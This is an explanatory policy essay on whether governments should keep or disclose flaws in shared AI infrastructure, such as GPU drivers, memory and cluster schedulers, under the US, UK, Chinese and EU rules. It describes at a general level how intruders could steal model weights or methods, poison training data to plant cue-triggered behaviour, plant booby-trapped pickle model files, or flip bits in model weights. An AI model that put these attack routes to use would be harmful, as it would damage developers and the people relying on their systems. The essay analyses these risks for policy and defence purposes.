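# Keeping software flaws secret for use against rival AI projects when both sides run the same components

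## The choice between keeping and reporting a flaw, and why AI developers are a special case

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and some police forces look for flaws in software and hardware that can let them into other people's computers. A government that finds one can either tell the maker, who can then repair the product for everybody, or keep the flaw secret and use it. Governments have faced this choice for decades over operating systems, phones and network equipment, and they now face it over the chips and software that companies and states use to build artificial intelligence (AI). Developers in rival and allied countries run many of the same products, so a flaw that a government keeps for use against one developer may also be in the machines of the developers it wants to protect.

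### Flaws, exploits and fixes

Suppose an engineer at an intelligence agency finds a flaw in the part of Windows that displays pictures, and a specially crafted image file gives its creator control of the computer. While Microsoft doesn't know about the flaw and hasn't fixed it, the flaw is a *zero-day vulnerability*, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The image file is an *exploit*, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause an effect. Once Microsoft learns of the flaw and publishes an update, the flaw becomes an *n-day vulnerability*, which is publicly known but still works on computers that haven't installed the update. The time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system is the *patch gap*. This period can be dangerous because attackers can study the update to find the flaw.

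The agency can keep the flaw secret for its own use, which is called *retention*, or tell Microsoft or the public so that somebody can fix it, which is called *disclosure*. In the United States, government agencies weigh the two options in a joint review called the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP).

Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* (2017), an essay on the history of American signals intelligence, uses Windows to show why the choice is awkward. A foreign military may run Windows, but so does much of the US government, so a flaw left unfixed exposes both. In the Second World War, Germany enciphered its messages on the Enigma machine and the United States used a different device, SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today both sides use the same operating systems and kinds of router.

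Buchanan points out that a disclosed flaw keeps some of its value to a spy, because it still works against targets that neglect their updates. Disclosure therefore protects only those who install the fix.

### The AI stack

At an AI developer the overlap can run several layers deep. The *AI stack* is the set of layers of hardware and software on which AI models are trained and run. From the bottom up:

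- The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the chip that does the arithmetic.
- The firmware, which runs on the chip's own board, and the driver, which runs on the host computer, pass work from the operating system to the chip.
- The container runtime starts each program in its own walled-off package, so that several jobs or customers can share one machine.
- The framework, such as PyTorch, turns a researcher's description of a model into operations that the chip can carry out.
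- The serving software loads a finished model and answers users' requests with it.
- The cluster scheduler decides which of perhaps thousands of machines runs which job, and when.

A *shared component* is a part of this stack used both by the developers a government wants to protect and by those it may want to attack. Large developers write some of their software and buy or download the rest, so the amount of sharing varies by layer.

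ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 policy paper calling for the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure, defines the sector more broadly, from chip design to the delivery of models to customers. It argues that weaknesses in AI systems extend across companies and that no single company can defend against them alone. This argument refers partly to the handful of firms whose models everyone else builds on. The same reasoning applies to those firms' suppliers, because one flawed driver could affect several model developers at once.

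### The dispute in brief

A state may want to keep a flaw secret because it offers a way into a rival's AI project, either to see how far the project has got or to stop it. Some strategists have argued in print for being ready to sabotage such projects. Ways in are hard to find, and a flaw no longer provides one once it has been reported and fixed. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a White House statement on when the government discloses flaws, wrote that disclosure can mean giving up intelligence that might thwart a terrorist attack, stop the theft of the nation's intellectual property, or reveal worse flaws that other attackers are already using. Keeping a flaw can therefore serve defence as well as attack. For example, an agency inside a thief's network may be the first to learn that the thief has an American company's files.

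Rob Joyce, who held the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, put the case more sharply in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do*. To disclose every flaw at once would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", he wrote, since adversaries would not end their own programmes in return. He added that the government sees little of what its adversaries have found, so its disclosures are unlikely to close the particular holes they use. (Joyce rejected the opposite extreme too: withholding everything was not, in his view, a responsible position.)

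The objection to keeping a flaw secret is that the same flaw sits in the clusters of the state's own developers and those of its allies, and secrecy leaves it in place when the government could have had it repaired. In its commentary on the 2017 charter of the US review process, the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, described the worry that secrecy can leave every user of a product open to attack, not only the government's targets. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) argued in *EXTRUST* that a serious withheld exploit also threatens the state itself, along with its economy and civil society. They thought it likely that several states already hold some of the same exploits, and they designed a cryptographic system with which governments could compare their stockpiles and learn of matches without revealing anything else.

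Joyce disagrees with Reinhold and colleagues about how often rival agencies find the same flaws. If they mostly find different ones, an agency that discloses a flaw does little to disarm its rivals, and keeping the flaw secret does little harm. If they often find the same ones, disclosure also deprives others of flaws they could have used. Both texts are about computer security in general, though, and the answer may differ between Windows and a GPU driver, which fewer people study and which protects a different kind of asset.

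### What an intruder could take or spoil

The most valuable thing on an AI developer's machines is the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of producing weights with the cost of using them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

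A stolen copy of a model's weights keeps working on the thief's computers after the developer fixes the flaw, and nobody else can recall it, change it or switch it off. The harm from most other breaches is easier to limit. An agency that reads a ministry's email through a flaw learns nothing new once the ministry fixes it, and a bank that loses card numbers can cancel the cards. Copying the weights can also be quick. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models reach terabytes, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at a gigabit per second.

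Stolen weights, like leaked documents, cannot be recalled, and losing them is worse because they are ready to run. Two things limit the loss. The size of the files makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block, as RAND points out, so a developer that watches its outgoing traffic may catch a theft before it is complete. A stolen model also becomes outdated as newer ones overtake it.

Daniel wanted agencies to ask whether the government could use a flaw for a short time and then disclose it. Keeping a flaw that exposes email secret for six months risks roughly six months of exposed email. But if the flaw gives access to a model's weights, someone else can cause the entire loss by exploiting it once during that time. A shorter period of secrecy makes the theft less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens.

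A developer could also lose its training code and the know-how it contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival that steals these methods could save years. Methods are also harder to confine than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and many can be explained in a conversation. Like weights, they can't be taken back once stolen, and they may stay useful for longer because a good method can serve several generations of models.

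An intruder who can write to a cluster as well as read from it can do harm without stealing anything. By altering the training data, the code or the saved copies of a half-trained model, the intruder could make the finished model worse, or plant behaviour in it that appears only on a certain cue. If the developer notices the tampering, it can undo the damage by returning to an earlier saved copy and paying again for the lost computing time, but otherwise it will release the altered model.

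A state might also want to sabotage a rival in this way, and the rival could exploit the same flaw against that state.

### "Nobody but us"

American officials have dealt with the conflict between keeping and reporting flaws through *NOBUS*, short for "nobody but us", the belief that only the government holding a flaw can find or use it. If that is true, the government can leave the flaw open and still consider its own side safe. In a passage that Buchanan quotes, Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said an agency should ask who else could exploit the weakness. For example, he saw no ethical or legal duty to try to patch an encryption flaw that would still take "four acres of Cray [super]computers" to use.

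Hayden's example rests on a physical barrier that would stop a rival from using the weakness even if it knew all about it. Flaws in drivers, frameworks and schedulers seldom have such a barrier. An intruder may first need a foothold on the cluster or a particular model of chip to practise on, but after that, others are kept out mainly because they don't know about the flaw. So for a shared component, the belief has to rest on secrecy. For as long as the government keeps the flaw, no other capable party must find it independently (*rediscovery*), the holder's own copy must not leak or be stolen, and the holder must be able to use the exploit without the target catching it and learning how it works.

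AI makes these conditions harder to meet in two ways. First, the parties that the secret must exclude are states and companies with advanced AI projects, so they have skilled engineers, a lot of computing power and daily familiarity with the component. Second, AI systems have begun to find many flaws themselves. ARI cites Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model has identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities, when a year earlier AI models were finding them in single or double digits. Contractors were still checking the reports, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even a fraction of it would weaken any assumption that a flaw will stay hidden because few people have the skill to look for it.

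None of this refutes NOBUS as an idea. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, defends it by arguing that failed examples discredit only those examples, and that the real technical question is how long exclusive access can last. That seems to be the right question. Buchanan judged the whole approach to be under serious stress, based on how far other states had caught up by 2017. But the length of exclusive access will differ for each component, and one can try to measure it.

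### What the evidence has to supply

Whether keeping a flaw in the AI stack makes the keeper's own side less safe depends on four quantities.

If a rival's project runs on chips and software that no friendly developer uses, a government can keep flaws in them secret with little risk to its own side, much as the Allies could with Enigma. The risk from each secret flaw grows as the two sides share more components.

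How quickly others find the same flaw determines whether Joyce or Reinhold and colleagues are closer to the truth, and it limits how long a government can safely wait before reporting it.

A government may lose a secret flaw to a thief or a careless employee even if nobody else would have found it. Daniel's published list of nine questions covers how widely the vulnerable system is used, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether the same intelligence is available by other means. It has no question about theft from the government itself.

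Intruders may not need such flaws. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 RAND study, lists 38 ways of attacking model weights in nine categories, including zero-days, flaws for which a fix already exists, and the misuse of existing credentials. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible ways for attackers at every level of capability to get a developer's methods. If intruders can usually get in without zero-days, a government that discloses one protects its developers less than the argument for disclosure assumes. It also gives up less, because its own operators could use the same alternatives against a rival.

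## What the written rules say about flaws in AI components

No government appears to have published rules specifically for flaws in AI components. Flaws in a GPU driver or a cluster scheduler fall under the same procedures as flaws in an email server, and the most detailed of those procedures is American.

The United States wrote the first version of its rules in 2010, acknowledged in 2014 that the review process existed, and released the text in 2016 in response to a lawsuit. Agencies failed to follow the rules for the first three years, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the computer security newsletter Zero Day. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in that period, and not in the way the rules required.

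The U.S. government's latest published rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), or VEP charter. Its main aim is to protect the public, critical infrastructure and the American economy by disclosing flaws, unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. On paper, then, an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify doing so.

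The charter is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress. Congress has legislated only on reporting. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees yearly figures. Intelligence agencies must also tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit.

### A GPU driver flaw in the American process

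Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a data-centre GPU driver. The flaw lets a program running inside a container take control of the whole machine. Developers in the United States, allied countries and a rival state all run this driver, and the team wants to use the flaw against a laboratory in the rival state.

A flaw enters the VEP only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known if the maker is aware of it or if information about it is public. The driver flaw therefore qualifies as long as the chip maker doesn't know about it. A flaw in the chip itself could qualify too, because the charter's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in hardware design. A driver flaw that the maker fixed last month would not qualify, even if many clusters still ran the old version, so an agency could use it without VEP review against a rival that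 hadn't installed the fix.

The agency that finds a flaw decides whether it meets the threshold. Title 50 required the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress which official makes that decision in each intelligence agency. Other agencies have no obvious way to challenge the decision when they haven't seen the flaw.

If the flaw qualifies, the team notifies the VEP's executive secretariat as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosure or secrecy. The NSA runs the secretariat. In this example one agency has found the flaw, wants to use it and keeps the records of the case, although the secretariat doesn't decide the outcome and the NSA has a defensive branch that could argue for disclosure. The case then runs to a timetable:

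1. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day and invites any with a stake in the matter (an "equity", hence the name of the process) to respond.
2. An agency that claims a stake has five business days to accept the recommendation or object.
3. An agency that objects holds talks with the NSA team and the secretariat within seven business days.
4. If they can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent. The board looks for consensus and votes if it finds none.
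5. An agency with a stake can contest the vote, which sends the dispute up to the National Security Council's machinery. If nobody contests it, the result is final.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible.

If each step took its full time, the chip maker would hear about the flaw about two months after the submission, or later if an agency contested the vote. The charter doesn't specify how many days may pass between finding a flaw and submitting it.

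The board can also choose something between secrecy and full disclosure. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn American and allied government bodies at a classified level, or inform the maker indirectly. It can also advise selected organisations on protecting themselves without telling them what the flaw is. For the driver, that might mean asking American AI developers to stop running different users' jobs on the same machine. The developers would have to accept the cost without knowing the reason, and a perceptive engineer might work out from the advice where to look for the flaw.

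If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. Between reviews, according to Zero Day, the decision stands unless the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting the flaw. At an AI developer, this safeguard works only if somebody notices the intrusion, traces it to the driver and tells the government. An intruder could copy a model's weights undetected and leave months before the next review.

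### The questions the board weighs

An annex to the charter sorts the board's questions into four groups. The defensive group is the longest. The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and the commercial and international groups have one question each. The table applies the main questions to the driver flaw.

| Group | Question | Answer for the driver flaw | Favours |
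|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Where and how widely do people use the product? | On AI clusters in many countries, including the United States | Disclosure |
| Defensive | What access does an attacker need first? | Permission to run a program on the machine | Retention, except on shared machines |
| Defensive | How likely are attackers to discover or acquire knowledge of the flaw? | Uncertain, but rival laboratories have engineers who know the driver well | Depends on the estimate |
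| Defensive | How much do users rely on the product's security? | Cloud companies rely on it to keep customers apart | Disclosure |
| Defensive | Will users install a fix? | Large operators can, though they may have to interrupt long jobs | Disclosure, if they do so quickly |
| Operational | How valuable is the flaw against important targets? | It offers a way further into a rival's cluster | Retention |
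| Operational | Could the agency get the same result by other means? | Perhaps, through stolen passwords or older flaws | Disclosure, if the alternatives work |
| Commercial | What would happen to relations with industry if the government's knowledge came out? | The chip maker and its customers would object | Disclosure |
| International | What would happen to foreign relations? | Allies whose developers run the driver would object | Disclosure |

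Most of the answers favour disclosure, but the charter assigns them no weights, and one strong operational reason could outweigh the rest. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist formerly at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for this kind of judgement. She said even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from a flaw in its own products, because it knows its direct customers better than it knows who has built its code into something else. A GPU maker has a similar problem, because it knows which cloud companies buy its chips but may not know which AI developers rent them.

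The question about breadth of use could mislead a board that is used to Windows. A driver for data-centre chips runs on far fewer machines than Windows, so counting them would make a flaw in the driver look minor, even though a few of those machines may hold the weights of the country's most capable models. The defensive group includes a question about the consequences of an attack, and a board member could raise the point there, but only a member who knew what was on the machines would think to do so.

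The access question has a similar weakness. An attacker must already be running a program on the machine to use the driver flaw. This makes the flaw fairly unimportant on one researcher's workstation, but any paying customer has the required access on a server that a cloud company rents out by the hour.

The question about how attackers might learn of a flaw covers acquiring knowledge of it as well as discovering it. Unlike Daniel's 2014 list, it therefore allows for theft from the government, which is how EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, reached other attackers.

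The commercial and international questions cover only damage to the government's relationships if others learn what it knew, so a board that expects to keep its secret could answer "little" to each. Losses at American AI developers belong in the defensive group, but losses at a British or French developer have no clear place in any group because the defensive question about installing fixes refers only to American government systems, businesses and consumers.

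Ten bodies have seats on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. None of them is specifically responsible for AI developers. Commerce comes closest, because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in cooperation with their developers. Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps private companies defend their networks. Energy would have its own stake, since its national laboratories run some of the world's largest GPU machines.

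Any of the three could argue for fixing the driver, but it is unclear whether they would win. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. If the government designated AI as critical infrastructure, as ARI proposes, it could assign one agency to protect the sector, and that agency would have a clear reason to claim a stake.

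### Weaknesses that never reach the board

The charter leaves several kinds of weakness out of the process altogether:

- a poor configuration that gives up security for the sake of availability, ease of use or resilience;
- misuse of a device's features to make it work in a non-standard way;
- misuse of engineering and configuration tools to change what a device can do;
- the discovery that a device or system has no security features by design.

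The drafters of these exclusions seem to have had factory equipment in mind, and the title of the 2010 version mentioned industrial control products. Many older industrial controllers obey any command that reaches them, and reporting this to the manufacturer would tell it nothing new. Similarly, researchers wrote some AI software for small groups of colleagues who trusted one another, and companies later ran it on clusters worth billions of dollars.

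Ray, a widely used cluster scheduler, shipped without authentication because its makers expected customers to run it only on trusted networks. If an agency found a rival's Ray cluster open to the internet, it could classify the weakness as poor configuration or as a lack of security by design, and in either case it would not need to submit the weakness. The weakness would also fail the threshold test, because Ray's makers know about it and have described it publicly.

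In Ray's case the exclusion does defenders little harm, since the government would have no secret to reveal. It could usefully tell them which clusters are exposed, but the VEP doesn't cover warnings to individual victims. A closed-source cluster manager could be a harder case. If one of its internal services accepted commands from anyone who could reach it, and the manual didn't mention this, customers wouldn't know about the weakness. An agency could still argue that the service was designed without security and withhold the discovery from the board. The charter's text leaves unclear whether that argument would succeed.

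The exclusion for misused features raises a similar problem. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code when someone opens the file, as Python's documentation warns. An agency that put a booby-trapped model file where a rival's engineers would download it would be misusing a documented feature, so it would seem not to need a review. But if the agency used a newly discovered bug to get the file past a scanner that checks for hidden code, that bug would qualify for review.

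The charter also makes exceptions when a non-disclosure agreement with a seller, or an understanding with a foreign government, prevents the United States from telling the maker about a flaw. In such cases the agency keeps its own list and reports to the chair of the board. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has left out. The details are in a classified annex. Congress gets the number in each category, also in classified form.

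The exception for purchases could cover the flaws that other attackers are most likely to have. Zero Day explains that a seller insists on a non-disclosure agreement when the sale isn't exclusive and it wants to offer the same flaw to other customers. If a broker sold the driver flaw to the NSA on those terms, the agency would have good reason to think somebody else might buy it too, which rules out NOBUS. The agreement could still keep the flaw out of the review meant to weigh this risk.

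Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the CIA and the NSA to report to Congress each year on flaws that intelligence agencies buy through foreign sellers, including the price, the seller's identity and the intended use. The agencies must also identify sellers that have supplied governments known to target Americans, journalists or dissidents. The requirement covers only foreign sellers and runs only through 2026, and the reports may be classified.

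### The published count

The government has published one set of figures, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports that 39 flaws were disclosed to makers or the public through the VEP in fiscal year 2023. Of these, agencies had submitted 29 for the first time, and the other ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years. Zero Day interprets the ten as flaws that the board had previously voted to keep secret.

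The ten cases suggest that the yearly review sometimes changes an outcome. The page doesn't give how long the government had kept those flaws or why it disclosed them. If it disclosed them because other attackers had started using them, the review came too late to prevent the harm.

The number of flaws the government kept that year and the total it reviewed remain secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate the disclosure rate. Officials have said in the past that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. If that rate applied to the 29 new cases, the government would have kept about three new flaws that year, but the published figure is also consistent with it disclosing only half and keeping 29. The figure also counts every flaw equally, so a government could disclose 39 minor ones and keep a few that matter far more.

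Title 50 also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that makers are known to have fixed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave no count, saying the intelligence agencies don't collect the information. Yet under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the maker, and the government may take other steps if the maker is too slow. If nobody counts the fixes, the board would probably struggle to know whether disclosure had protected anyone.

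Congress has required yearly reports since 2019, and in 2022 it also required publication of the unclassified part. The office doesn't appear to have published a page for any year since 2023. The one page it did release includes no product names. No public record shows that the board has considered a GPU driver, a machine learning framework or any other AI component.

### Britain, China and the European Union

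GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, outlined its own process a year after the American charter (GCHQ 2018). The test is similar: according to *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, GCHQ keeps a flaw secret only if doing so has a clear and overriding benefit for national security. The same page mentions the harm that flaws can do to allies' systems as well as British ones, while the American questions hardly mention harm to allies. GCHQ would therefore have somewhat more reason to consider an American or French laboratory running the faulty driver than American officials would have to consider a British one.

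The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies that looks at the flaw, an Equity Board that brings in other departments when necessary, and an oversight committee that checks that the process is working. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, leads the committee, and the board's chair usually comes from the NCSC too. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

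The Commissioner, who is independent of GCHQ, oversees the British process, and his staff sat in on a board meeting in 2019. The American charter has no equivalent outside inspector. But the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence agencies. The British outline doesn't specify which other departments attend, so AI developers can't tell whether anybody there represents them.

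Both processes begin once an agency knows of a flaw, whereas China's rules determine how the state learns of flaws that other people find. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, a maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and few makers can finish a fix in that time. Independent researchers don't have to report to the ministry, but they may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the maker.

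The ministry has shown that it expects to be told about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software worldwide, to the volunteers who maintain it. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed it promptly. Frameworks such as PyTorch are also free software with developers in many countries, so a Chinese engineer who finds a flaw in one could also be expected to tell the ministry promptly.

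For the GPU driver, the Chinese rule complicates the case for disclosure. If the NSA tells the chip maker about the flaw, and the maker sells in China and follows the regulations, the Chinese ministry hears about it two days later. If the ministry shared the report with China's intelligence services, they could use the flaw against American clusters until the fix was released, and then during the patch gap. How fully foreign companies comply isn't publicly known, so the size of this risk is uncertain. The risk is a stronger reason for the agency to help the maker prepare a fix quickly than to keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because the same reporting rule would apply if another company found the flaw and told the maker.

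The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report unfixed flaws to public bodies, but it covers far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale, but it can delay doing so on security grounds.

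A flaw that only the NSA knows about would not trigger the European reporting duty, because the maker would have nothing to report. If the NSA used the driver flaw against a target, and the target's engineers traced the attack and complained to the chip maker, the flaw could reach emergency teams across Europe within days. European developers could then try to protect themselves, but many more people would also know about an unfixed flaw.

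### Gold Eagle and its relation to the VEP

In 2026 the United States created a new channel through which it too receives unfixed flaws. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, find and confirm them, and organise the fixes. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

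The administration launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Officials quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that it would use AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would decide which to fix first. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a legal news site, CISA's existing disclosure programmes continue alongside Gold Eagle.

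A cloud company that used an AI model to find the GPU driver flaw could report it to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which would check the report and pass it to the chip maker. Most finders probably won't do this. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody will see the clearinghouse as the first place to take a flaw, though it could help when a fix needs national coordination. A GPU driver fix fits that description because dozens of cloud companies and laboratories have to install it at about the same time.

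Gold Eagle also creates a new central collection of unfixed flaws. In the same article, Moussouris warned that such a collection is "a juicy target for adversaries", who could steal everything in a single break-in. Officials quoted by The Record said they were building a way to distribute flaws without leaks. SC Media reported that the administration hadn't specified how it would protect the data or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

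None of the published texts explains how Gold Eagle relates to the VEP. The executive order doesn't mention the VEP, and the VEP's charter predates the clearinghouse by almost nine years. Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, which includes the NSA, are involved in Gold Eagle and also have seats on the VEP board. They could easily coordinate in private, but the public has no way of knowing whether they do.

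This omission matters most when the clearinghouse finds a flaw through its own scanning. The government then knows about a flaw that the maker doesn't, which is the situation the VEP was set up to handle. The order makes the clearinghouse responsible for getting flaws fixed, which suggests that it should send the driver flaw straight to the chip maker. But the text doesn't prevent the NSA from asking for a review first, or from using what it sees while the maker works on a fix. A standard closing clause also leaves every department's existing legal powers intact.

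A company might also report a flaw that the NSA has already decided to keep. The report would prove that somebody else had found the flaw, and the maker would probably hear about it soon, so the NSA would gain little by keeping it secret. One of the clearinghouse's tasks is to "deconflict" scanning, which officials say is meant to keep several teams from wasting effort on the same flaw. No evidence contradicts them, though the word could also be read to mean steering scanners away from flaws that agencies want to keep.

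The order also offers the government a new way to find flaws itself. AI developers can voluntarily give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. If the NSA used such a model to find the flaw in the GPU driver, the VEP charter would apply just as it does to a flaw found by hand. A board that meets monthly may struggle if models find hundreds of flaws. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, and *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) both call for changes to the process for this reason.

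## Which components rivals and allies share, and what a flaw in each gives an intruder

NVIDIA and AMD regularly fix GPU driver flaws much like the imagined one. The driver is one of several layers that American, allied and Chinese developers share.

Developers' technical reports are the best evidence of which chips they use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported in July 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on H800s. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. The same driver runs both chips. Meta reported in July 2024 that it had used up to 16,384 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips from the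 same generation.

### GPU drivers

NVIDIA published fixes for a batch of driver flaws on 19 May 2026, according to *Security Bulletin* (2026), an entry in Vulners' database of flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* puts the number of flaws at 14. The most severe, rated 8.8 out of 10, was a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, when an attacker can put something else there.

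Another flaw in the batch is much like the imagined one. According to its entry in the public catalogue of flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core lacked a permission check. Someone with an ordinary account on the machine could use the gap to gain higher privileges, read or change data, or run code. The attacker needs that account first, so the flaw offers no way in from the internet. As of late May, CISA knew of no attacks using it.

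The entry covers NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards, its RTX workstation cards and its data-centre GPUs, which NVIDIA's bulletins call Tesla. All three driver branches that NVIDIA maintained for Linux had the flaw, so a developer on an older branch was no safer. This breadth weakens any claim to NOBUS ("nobody but us"), because a rival agency without a data-centre chip can look for such a flaw using a gaming card in an ordinary PC. It may then have to rework the exploit for the larger chip, but it will already have found the flaw, which is the hard part.

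The flaw is most dangerous on rented servers, as the imagined one would be. But even on a machine used by only one AI developer, an attacker who had stolen a junior engineer's password could use the flaw to take over the whole machine, including any model weights loaded there.

The May batch also included a flaw in Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that splits one chip between several users. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* lists data corruption or a hang as the result, so the flaw is useful for disruption but not for theft. Fixes take time to reach users. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), a tracking page for the operating system Amazon supplies to its cloud customers, dates the repaired driver packages to 8 June. Customers who relied on those packages waited 20 days after NVIDIA's bulletin for the fix, although they could have installed NVIDIA's own version sooner.

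Installing the fix can also interrupt work. OSG (2026), which coordinates a pool of research computers in the United States, told its members to update their drivers as soon as practical, starting with machines that several users share. It warned that some updates would require restarting GPU jobs or rebooting. An AI developer in the middle of a long training run therefore has a reason to wait, and waiting lengthens the patch gap for American and Chinese laboratories alike.

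AMD's bulletins show the overlap more directly, because they list flaws chip by chip. AMD designed its MI308X accelerator for China under the export rules, and sells the closely related MI300X elsewhere. In a bulletin that May, AMD (2026) described a flaw in how both chips isolate the circuits that decode JPEG images. A malicious customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the real one with others, might be able to read and change another customer's data. An American agency that kept this flaw secret to use against MI308X clusters in China would have left MI300X clusters in the United States open to the same attack.

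AMD found the flaw itself and released a fix for both chips in December 2024, about 17 months before the bulletin. The update protected customers who installed it, but they had no warning of the flaw until the bulletin, so those who put off updating didn't know they were exposed. An agency that found the flaw by studying the update could have used it, without VEP review, against customers who had not yet updated.

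AMD's fix dates also differ between chips. It fixed three less serious flaws on the MI300X in December 2024 but did not fix them on the MI308X until June or July 2025. Nothing suggests that AMD delayed on purpose, and owners of the older MI210 waited until September 2025 for two of the same fixes. Still, a maker's release schedule can leave one side exposed for half a year longer than the other, which changes how much a government gains or loses by disclosing a flaw.

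AMD (2026) reported in an earlier bulletin, from February, that it had left debugging code active in the firmware of its video decoder. The flaw affected the MI300X, MI308X and MI325X accelerators and several desktop graphics cards. AMD released a fix for the accelerators in November 2024 and one for the desktop cards in June 2025. As with NVIDIA's driver, anyone could have studied the flaw on a cheap desktop card.

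### GPU memory

Some flaws lie in the memory chips, where a software update can't remove them. A memory cell stores a bit as a small electrical charge. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of cells can drain charge from neighboring rows until a bit flips. This effect, *Rowhammer*, lets a program change memory that it has no permission to touch. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

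*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of a bit-flipping attack on an NVIDIA GPU. A University of Toronto team used the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and flipped bits in the weights of another user's model on the same card. In the worst case the model's accuracy dropped from 80 per cent to almost nothing, though the attack stole nothing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch on *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data.

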